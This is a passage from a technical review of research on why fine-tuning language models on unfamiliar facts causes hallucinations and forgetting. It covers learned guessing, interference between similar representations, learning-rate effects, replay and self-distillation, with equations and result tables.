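Here |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Accuracy is the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly. The fit has an R² of 0.86, so the two fractions account for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. According to the equation, learning every Unknown example in a training set that is half Unknown lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 at early stopping to 38.8 after 50 epochs.

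Accuracy also fell on seven relations that never appeared in training, such as who founded an organisation or wrote a book. It fell by up to 6 points, compared with 14 for the trained relations, and the coefficients shrank to 3.2 and −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took the drop on untrained relations as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds.

They then trained models on one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of test questions the models answered correctly, first at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

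| Trained only on | All test facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |

A model that had fully learned 6,142 Unknown facts gave wrong answers on more than four in ten of the facts it had reliably known before. But its accuracy on WeaklyKnown test facts rose from 6.5 to 12.2 per cent, although it had not trained on any of them. Erasure alone would not produce that gain, so the training must also have changed which answers the model gave.

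### Why half-known facts helped most

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result. Compared with fine-tuning on HighlyKnown examples, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test facts by almost ten points and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. This is probably because the model already retrieves HighlyKnown facts reliably, so training on them leaves little to improve. The model has also stored MaybeKnown facts, but it retrieves them only with some prompts. Training on them makes retrieval more reliable, and the improvement extends to other facts that the model recalls just as unreliably.

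Training on these examples also has side effects. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted facts in the same way for two other models and fine-tuned each on only its MaybeKnown facts. In Qwen2-7B, 7,144 of the 34,426 HighlyKnown facts dropped to a lower category, as did 4,809 of 34,739 in LLaMA3-8B. Other facts moved up, including 2,459 that had been Unknown to Qwen2. Some of this movement is noise, since repeating the test on an unchanged model also shifts facts between categories, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part of it to the training. In a second round of fine-tuning, they used a form of replay, mixing in a sample of the HighlyKnown facts to protect them.

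Developers have acted on these findings. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the makers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples that agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Teaching a model to say it does not know

Filtering out unknown facts leaves a model with no practice in handling questions it cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model does with such questions. They proposed that during fine-tuning it learns a single "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar, namely the distribution of responses that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

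P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum is over those examples, and s_i is the target answer or reward for each. P must be the same for all of them because the model cannot match answers to questions.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both resulting models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four options, and the second's approached half B and half C.

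A model's default answer to unfamiliar questions can therefore be something more useful than a guess. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to the unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then gave mostly correct answers to familiar questions and increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. When they instead replaced the answers to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model said "I don't know" regardless of what it knew.

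Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern, which qualifies Goldberg's case for it. In one version of the multiple-choice task, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or a refusal lost 3. A random guess among four options then averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which beats refusing, and the model learned to guess when it didn't know. When refusing carried no penalty, it learned to refuse. The model's behavior depended on what training rewarded for unfamiliar questions, and supervised training could produce the same behavior once the researchers had identified those questions.

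Gekhman and colleagues tried this relabelling on a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6 per cent after 50 epochs, and declined the rest. It got 61.8 per cent of its answers right at both points, whereas the accuracy of the model trained on the real answers fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. But the first model's correct answers made up only about 36 and then 34 per cent of the whole test, fewer than the second model gave, because it also declined questions that it could have got right.

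### How guessing could spread to facts the model knows

The blind guess explains errors on unfamiliar questions but not the fall from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent on HighlyKnown facts, because Kang's models still answered familiar questions well. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) suggests that the damage spreads to familiar facts through attention.

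They analysed a one-layer transformer that receives two tokens, a subject s and a question type p. Attention divides a total weight of 1 between them, α_s for the subject and α_p for the question type. The scores for the possible answers are

α_s W φ(s) + α_p W φ(p)

where φ turns a token into a vector and W is the matrix that stores the facts. The first term points to answers connected with this particular subject. The second points to answers that are common for this type of question, such as "actor" when the question asks for somebody's occupation. Ghosal and colleagues define the salience S of a fact as the score that the subject alone gives to its correct answer. They prove that the model answers wrongly once α_s falls to d/S or below, for some constant d. A weakly stored fact therefore fails after a small shift of attention, while a well-stored one survives a larger shift. Fine-tuning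 on weakly stored facts pushes attention away from the subject, and fine-tuning on well-stored facts pushes it back. Throughout the proof, W stays the same, so a fact that the model can no longer state is still present in the weights.

Fine-tuning can cause this harm even when the model has already seen the facts. In their simulations, the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could recall all of them in the original format, yet fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10 per cent better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest. With real questions and two seven-billion-weight models, fine-tuning on the better-known half of the data gave results 4 to 7 per cent better than fine-tuning on the lesser-known half. Schulman's distinction between facts inside and outside the pretraining data is therefore too sharp, because how well the model stored a fact also matters.

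### Unfamiliar facts of a single type

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, first posted in November 2025, Dang, Hu and colleagues measured attention directly. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, describes 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on biographies of 2,000 of these people in continued pretraining. They then used half of the 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

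A baseline model learned to answer questions about known facts of all four types. For each of four other models, the researchers replaced one type entirely with unknown facts and left the other three unchanged. The percentages below are for test facts of the replaced type. The model had read these test facts in the biographies.

| Type of fact | All training facts known | This type unknown in training |
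|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Field of study | 51.9 | 24.4 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

Accuracy on the other three types fell by at most about 3 points. On real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9 per cent to between 14.3 and 17.9 per cent.

In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues replaced between 5 and 100 per cent of the facts of one type with facts the model did not know. When the remaining known facts of that type stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed those known facts, even a 5 per cent replacement did severe damage. They conclude that unfamiliarity within one type of fact matters more than the overall share of new facts. Removing the known facts also left far fewer training questions of that type, which may explain part of the difference.

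The damage was also large in bigger models. After a single epoch, accuracy on the affected type fell relative to the baseline by 81 per cent in Qwen3-8B and by 74 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B. This is hard to reconcile with the PaLM experiments, where the first epochs did almost no harm. One difference is that the small model had learned about half of its unknown training facts after three epochs, whereas PaLM 2-S had learned few at early stopping. Another is that the invented biographies were recent additions to the model and may have been easier to disrupt than facts from pretraining. But their recency cannot fully explain the harm, because accuracy still fell by 37 per cent in a version with real facts.

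As the share of unknown facts rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer, and accuracy also fell. To test whether the drop in attention caused the drop in accuracy, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before fine-tuning. This reduced the damage to performance on the affected type and on the real questions. But the penalty restricts everything the attention layers do, so the result doesn't show that attention to names in particular was the cause.

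How far the damage spread also depended on wording. After a model was trained on unknown facts through reasoning tasks, such as saying whether a birth year was odd, its accuracy on the same tasks fell by 25.6 per cent. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning in different words. A general habit of making things up should not depend so much on phrasing. The pattern looks more like the interference in the penguin simulations, which was greatest between inputs with similar representations.

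### Lost, out of reach or guessed over

After fine-tuning, a model may give a new wrong answer because it has lost the fact, because it fails to retrieve it, or because it has become more likely to guess, giving a plausible answer without retrieving anything. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately count the first two together as hallucinations. Their main tests also cannot isolate an increase in guessing, because PaLM 2-S was already guessing before fine-tuning, as its answers about Benedict show. Measuring that increase would require letting the model decline to answer, both before and after the training.

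The remedies are just as ambiguous. Changing the unknown answers to "I don't know" stops teaching the model to guess, but it also removes thousands of new associations between names and answers, and so most of the weight changes that could interfere with old facts. Filtering has the same two effects. The timing of the damage fits interference somewhat better, since the harm in the PaLM experiments grew as the model memorised the answers, whereas Goldberg expected memorised answers to be harmless. A changed preference among answers could also contribute. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a "Frequency Shock", in which a fine-tuned model answers too often with rare names from its training set and too seldom with common names missing from it.

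Some of the lost accuracy must come from failed retrieval. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts of all four types and put known facts only at the end, where they made up 20 per cent of the data. Accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained on known facts throughout, and attention to names recovered. Shuffling the same data worked less well. The late examples concerned other people, so the model could not have relearned the test people's birth years or universities from them. That information must have stayed in the weights. The method even helped with types of fact that the late examples didn't cover. A 2026 reproduction tested the rival explanations with invented place names, and other experiments have found that forgotten facts leave traces.

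## Adding new facts at different stages of training

Fine-tuning comes late in training and usually uses only new material. It may do damage because a network that has already trained on trillions of tokens is harder to change safely than one earlier in training, or because the old material that would correct the damage is missing. To separate these explanations, researchers take checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and train each on the same new facts. They also vary the text that accompanies the facts.

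### How a model comes to guess about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues ran their tests mainly on a transformer with eight layers and 44 million weights, small enough to train from scratch many times. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Doubling the number of people roughly doubled how long the model stalled before learning facts about individuals.

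The researchers explain the stall by how corrections travel through the network. When the model gets Zhu's birthplace wrong, gradient descent corrects the weights at the positions attention used for the answer. Early in training, attention spreads over irrelevant words, so little of the correction reaches the weights that process his name. Once attention connects the answer to the name, the feed-forward layers can store facts about him much faster.

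When the stall ended, the model began to make confident errors about people who were not in its training data. For 16,000 such people, the best possible prediction was to give each answer a probability based on how common it was. Instead, the model began to favour particular wrong answers, perhaps because an unfamiliar name partly matches the keys for people in the training data. It was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those in its training data.

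When fine-tuning introduces a new person, the model therefore starts out confidently wrong about them, and training has to undo that mistake first. Under the overlap formula from the penguin simulations, a larger error on a new item causes larger changes to the outputs for similar old items.

### What fine-tuning on new people does

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on 1,000 to 16,000 new people and none of the original 64,000. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when the training set contained more new people. The loss on the original people rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline, which overstates the damage because the model still got some of their attributes right.

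Training on a narrow set of people does no such harm if they already appeared in the model's pretraining data. In another run, the researchers pretrained a model on data about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared far more often than the rest. The model learned these "celebrities" well but got only about half of the other people's attributes right. Fine-tuning on the lesser-known people alone raised that figure to nearly 70 per cent, with no sudden collapse. Similarly, half-known facts were the most useful to train on in the PaLM experiments.

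To find where the damage occurs, the researchers first examined attention. The attention patterns that gather the parts of a name and connect the answer to it hardly changed during fine-tuning. The researchers then trained a network without attention, a single feed-forward layer of 256 hidden units, to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. Training this network on new pairs reproduced the main features of the collapse. Overwriting in a feed-forward memory is therefore enough to produce the effect, though other changes may contribute in the full model.

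Dang and colleagues, by contrast, saw attention to names fall when they fine-tuned on unknown facts. The format may explain the difference. The new biographies had the same form as the old ones, so the existing attention patterns still worked, whereas Dang and colleagues switched their models from biographies to questions and answers. The attention measurements also record only where a model attends, not what information it retrieves from there.

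### What replay can and cannot prevent

In further runs, Zucchet and colleagues mixed biographies of the original people into fine-tuning on 4,000 new ones. The old biographies made up between a third and 97 per cent of the mix. This replay reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the model rebuild what it had lost, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. This is probably because a model learns little from examples it already gets right, so the old biographies produce strong corrections only after the new ones have done some damage.

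*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) also points to staying in the training data as the main protection against losing learned facts. The study tracked individual facts while a model learned the code numbers of medical terms. The model learned facts faster when it already had some hidden knowledge of them, but that knowledge did not protect correct answers from later loss.

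Replay can even help a model learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mixed general web text into training on a target subject while keeping the total number of steps fixed. With the best mixture, the model used the target data 1.87 times as efficiently for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Interleaving slowed new learning in the penguin network, but the two results are compatible. The penguin simulation measured how quickly the network learned one item, while the newer experiments measured how well a model did on a whole subject at the end of training.

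### Invented facts in a real pretraining run

The biography models are tiny and were trained on only one kind of text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used OLMo, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3. They took checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and resumed pretraining on the original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of the batch with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words, and some only once.

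Their tests asked the model to complete a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of it, or a statement that combined several sentences. Let ℓ be the log probability that the model gives to the right completion. The first measure, effectivity, is the immediate gain from one exposure:

E = ℓ_peak − ℓ_before

Here ℓ_before is the value just before the exposure and ℓ_peak is the highest value in the next 50 steps. The second measure, retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

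R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_start) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_start)

where ℓ_start is the value before the model first saw the passage.

Each exposure raised the probability at once, and some of the gain then faded. Effectivity was higher in the model with seven billion weights than in the one with one billion, but it didn't change significantly with the age of the checkpoint. Forgetting followed a regular curve:

ΔR ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

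The model thus lost as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. For passages repeated word for word, the constant a for exact recall was 0.26 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.20 at the latest, so the latest checkpoint forgot most slowly. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the checkpoints at the same constant learning rate.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model must see a fact again before the gain from the last exposure fades, or the gains never add up. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made this harder, because the model forgot faster even though it learned more from each exposure. A fact that appears only in a brief fine-tuning run gets no exposures after that run, no matter how much training the model has already had.

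### Knowledge entropy and the effect of the learning rate

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with OLMo checkpoints and the same kind of invented passages. They began with the feed-forward lookup, in which each layer adds up stored vectors in different amounts. Let c_i be the average size of the coefficient on vector i over many tokens, and let q_i be its share of the total for the layer. The layer's knowledge entropy is

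H = −Σ q_i log q_i

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. It is high when a layer draws on its vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few. It fell steadily throughout pretraining.

A larger coefficient also gives that vector a larger gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed that new facts keep overwriting the same few heavily used vectors late in pretraining. They trained each checkpoint on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with the invented passages mixed in. The table gives their results for the one-billion-weight model at two learning rates. "Learned" is the percentage improvement in the log probability of the invented facts, and "lost" is the percentage fall in the average score on six tests of science and common sense.

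| Age of checkpoint | Learned, rate 0.0004 | Lost, rate 0.0004 | Learned, rate 0.0001 | Lost, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 steps | 25.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| 369,000 steps | 24.8 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 3.2 |
| 554,000 steps | 21.4 | 17.0 | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| 738,000 steps | 18.8 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 7.3 |

At the higher learning rate, older checkpoints learned less and lost more. At the lower rate, the oldest checkpoint learned slightly more than the youngest, though it still lost more. The oldest checkpoint had reached the end of its learning rate schedule, so restarting at 0.0004 was also a bigger jump for it than for the younger ones.

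These results conflict less with those of Chang and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Chang's effectivity measures the gain just after an exposure, while Kim's measure also includes what the model forgot by the end of the run. For facts it had seen only once, the oldest model in Kim's experiment assigned a lower probability after the run than before it. The two experiments also used different surrounding text. When Kim and colleagues replaced the biomedical abstracts with web text closer to the original pretraining data, the gap in learning between young and old checkpoints shrank from 6.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Models of any age may thus learn about as much from an exposure, but unfamiliar text and large steps make older ones forget more of it.

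The evidence that low entropy causes the problem is weaker. Entropy correlates with learning at 0.94 across the checkpoints, but so would almost anything else that falls steadily during pretraining. To test causation, Kim and colleagues strengthened the half of the keys that the final model used least. The model then learned more and forgot less, but still did worse than an ordinary mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar entropy. The same intervention tended to hurt earlier checkpoints.

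### When new people become easier to learn

Earlier training can also make new facts easier to learn. In an appendix, Zucchet and colleagues divided their 64,000 people into groups and trained a model on one group after another. The model learned later groups more easily than earlier ones, probably because its attention patterns had improved. This continued until the learning rate became so low that the weights could hardly change.

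Further training improved the model's recall machinery, but forgetting also sped up and remained much faster than learning. Near the end, when the learning rate was very low, the model sometimes remembered the second-to-last group better than the last. Performance on earlier groups sometimes recovered a little without any replay, so at least part of the initial drop was not permanent. When the group changed many times at a high learning rate, the model also lost some of its ability to learn new groups.

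### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They compared checkpoints of the one-billion-weight OLMo at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was better before fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned both to follow instructions, it scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of that skill and about 2 per cent lower on several general benchmarks. The effect did not appear in a seven-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

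The proposed cause is progressive sensitivity: a change of the same size does more harm the longer a model has trained. The researchers showed this by adding random noise to the weights of small models. They also analysed a linear network that learns patterns in the data from the strongest to the weakest, much like the groupings in McClelland's table of animals. If σ_n is the strength of the nth pattern, d the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise, then learning that pattern changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

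(2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n

For a strong pattern, this number is negative, so the benefit of learning it can outweigh the added exposure to noise. Once σ_n falls below 2dγ², learning each further pattern makes the noisy network perform worse. Rare facts that a model learns late in pretraining might be fragile in this way, but the experiments measured general ability and text prediction, not individual facts.

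The OLMo checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay matters more than the number of tokens. Their explanation relies on sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. In simple gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A falling rate raises that limit and lets the model settle in a sharper region, where a fine-tuning step of ordinary size does more damage.

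Two of the models studied in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Apertus and SmolLM3, allow a test of this idea. Their warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant for a long stretch and lowers it only in the last phase. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant stretch and rose steeply when the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the amount of training alone were responsible, forgetting should have grown throughout the constant stretch.

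Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models had one to three billion weights. Learning-rate decay also can't explain all of the fragility. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of a separate set of small models, and those trained on more tokens were nevertheless more fragile.

Rofin and colleagues also compared learning rates during fine-tuning. At the same training loss, models trained at a lower rate kept more of their general ability, though they still forgot some. This counts against the earlier prediction, based on the penguin network, that smaller steps would be a poor substitute for interleaving.

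Developers could instead change pretraining, but this has drawbacks. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that learning rate decay improves a model's scores after pretraining but makes it less adaptable. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. It reports that models that adapted better to new tasks sometimes kept less of what they could do before.

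### Whether old networks stop learning

Forgetting more is different from losing the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, in blocks of 5 billion tokens. After each full rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned. In all but the smallest models, earlier training helped at first. Eventually every model became slower to learn Vietnamese, and the larger ones held out longer:

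T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of blocks before the decline begins. By this formula, the decline begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Many current models train on more tokens than that, but these figures extrapolate far beyond the largest model tested. The three smallest models also slowed down when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so abrupt changes of data can't be the only cause.

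However, the effect is small. Before the decline, the largest model had improved by little more than 1.5 per cent, and changes of this size were hard to distinguish from differences between languages. How a model learns a whole language may also be weak evidence of how it learns a single fact.

### New facts in mixed text

Being late in training does not seem to be the main obstacle, because finished models can keep their general abilities when the new training text resembles the old. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six models on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. Only about 30 to 40 per cent of the page addresses were new to the web collection. The rest had been collected before, so the data contained a good deal of unplanned replay. Average scores on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01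 of their starting values.

All six models improved by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff. On questions about earlier events, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.4. These net changes include many individual losses. OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 7.8 per cent of the older questions and from right to wrong on 5.7 per cent, though lucky guesses account for some of these changes.

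New facts may also not account for all of the gains. Five of the six models improved by similar amounts on questions from pages published after all of the training text. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence against memorisation, but it also suggests the models improved on questions about recent news in general. Gains tended to be smaller in models with more pretraining tokens per weight, which fits a loss of plasticity, but a comparison of six models from different developers cannot establish that.

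*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn the content of particular documents. The researchers added 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical cases to batches that otherwise held general pretraining text. Under conditions close to those of the original pretraining, the seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 initially answered 34.3 per cent of factual multiple-choice questions correctly. Repeating the documents raised this to 37.2 per cent, while training on explanations of the same material in other forms raised it to 42.3 per cent. On questions that required an inference, repetition added less than one percentage point and the explanations added almost ten. A finished model could thus still acquire usable knowledge, but mixing in general text was not enough if the new material appeared in only one form.

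The biography experiments show how much the data mixture matters early in training. Zucchet and colleagues trained one model on biographies of a subset of people and then on those of all 128,000, so most people were added partway through. The model ended up getting about 95 per cent of attributes right, and this schedule worked better than including everyone from the start. Adding new people did no lasting harm because the original ones stayed in the data.

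A checkpoint's age does add to the risk. In Kim's experiment, the oldest checkpoint lost nearly twice as much as the youngest at the higher learning rate. But cutting that rate to a quarter reduced the oldest checkpoint's loss from 19.5 to 7.3 per cent, less than the youngest had lost at the higher rate. None of these studies varied age, learning rate and data mixture independently, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributes. The results do suggest that unmixed data and large steps cause more of the damage than age does, and that much of the apparent effect of age comes from a learning rate that had already decayed.

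## New place names that damage facts about real cities

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied which old facts a new fact puts at risk by teaching a model the locations of made-up places. Some of these places had names that looked like those of real cities, and others had random identifiers. The researchers then tested what the model still knew about real places.

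The researchers began by repeating the PaLM experiments of Gekhman and colleagues on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights. The training set contained 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, with other HighlyKnown facts held back for testing. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93 per cent in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the Unknown facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent. Accuracy fell further on MaybeKnown facts, which the model had stored less firmly, dropping from about 64 to 43 per cent.

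Half of the training examples were old facts, so this training already included a form of replay. But practising these facts did not protect others of the same kind. At the end, the model still got 99 per cent of the practised facts right, against 78 per cent of the test facts.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Schulman argues that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without grounds, which is called *learned guessing*. Kaplan and colleagues reason that if this is right, any set of unknown facts should do similar harm, whatever the new subjects are called.

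*Limited capacity* means the weights can store only so much information, and new facts displace old ones as the weights fill up. The harm should then grow with the number of new facts and extend broadly across everything the model has learned. The names should again make no difference.

*Interference*, the explanation from the penguin simulations, predicts that the harm will fall mainly on old subjects that the model represents much like the new ones. It also predicts that new subjects unlike anything familiar will do little harm, even in large numbers.

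A rough calculation makes it less likely that the damage comes from a lack of storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). By that estimate, a model with seven billion weights could hold more factual knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reach 2 bits per weight when they see each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they see it 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from several studies.

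Even at 1 bit per weight, Qwen2.5-1.5B could store about 1.5 billion bits. Identifying one country out of roughly 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so the locations of a million new places take 7.6 million bits, or about 0.5 per cent of that capacity. Adding a random eight-character identifier for each place, at 32 bits each, keeps the total under 3 per cent. A million such facts could exceed the model's remaining capacity only if pretraining had already used almost all of it.

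### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues used a single question, "Which country is X located in?", so that only the name of the place varied. To make city-like names, they split real place names into tokens and recombined them, keeping first tokens at the start and last tokens at the end, so Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any that matched a real place. The other names were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each invented place a real country at random, using each country about equally often.

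The researchers trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts. It learned all of them in every condition and kept at least 90 per cent accuracy on the old facts in the training set. On known facts outside the training set, accuracy fell by several points with city-like names even at small scales, and by 39 points at a million facts. With the identifiers, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale.

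The answers could also have caused the damage, since the model was learning to output "Greece" in new contexts. To test this, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or with random country labels. The table shows the loss of accuracy on known facts, in percentage points, after training on a million new facts.

| Names of the new places | Real countries | Invented countries | Random country labels |
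|---|---|---|---|
| City-like | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Random identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The type of answer made almost no difference. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, because a place with a random identifier takes at least as much capacity to store as Bergadena. It is also evidence against the model learning a general habit of guessing, because both sets of places gave it equal practice in stating answers it had not known.

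### Four degrees of overlap

Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show whether damage increases with similarity. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with pieces of random identifiers.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how close the model's representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. As a second measure, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's representations, to tell cities from other things. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts with each kind of name.

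| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities (last layer) | Probability of "city" according to the probe | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss increases at each step, in the same order as the similarity. The researchers measured similarity before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have produced it. The cosine ordering held at all but the earliest layers, and it held again in two repetitions with fewer names. The probe is weaker evidence because it gave a clear ordering only in the last few layers and in only one of the two repetitions.

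Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap as semantic, meaning that the model represents Bergadena as something like a city. But the city-like names are also built from the tokens of real names, and each replacement removed a familiar token as well as making the name less like a city's. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage comes from Bergadena being a plausible city and how much from its sharing "Berg" with Bergamo. Dang and colleagues found that damage depends more on shared wording than on meaning, but this doesn't settle the question because they varied the wording around a person's name, not the name itself.

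Training on an invented name can directly damage facts about real cities whose names share its tokens. Each token has its own input vector, so training on Bergadena changes the vector for "Berg" wherever it occurs. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derived an approximate formula for how a training step on one input affects a transformer's prediction for another. One term measures how similar the two inputs' internal representations are at each layer, and a separate term counts the tokens they share. Testing an invented name that the model treats as a city but that shares no tokens with real ones would help to separate the two effects.

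### Movement in the internal representations

If interference causes the loss, training on city-like names should also disturb the model's representations of real places. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the representation at the last token of each test subject's name, in layer 14 of 28, and compared it with the original during training:

RD_t = average of [1 − cos(H_0, H_t)]

Here H_0 is the representation before fine-tuning and H_t is the representation after t steps. This drift reached about 5 per cent within the first epoch for both kinds of name, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11 per cent with city-like names.

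The representations of the real places also moved relative to one another. On average, they moved away from those of the invented places, with the cosine between the two groups falling by about 0.09. The model seems to have displaced the real cities as it learned to tell them apart from the invented ones. This differs somewhat from the penguin network, where the robin took on the penguin's answers. Drift and forgetting occurred together in these runs, but the measurements alone can't establish that the drift caused the forgetting.

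### Constraining the outputs instead of the weights

Self-distillation trains a model on new data while holding its output probabilities close to those of a teacher copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved that version as the teacher. They then trained on the mixture of known and unknown facts with the loss

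L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same training examples, and λ sets the weight of this term. This requires no additional old data.

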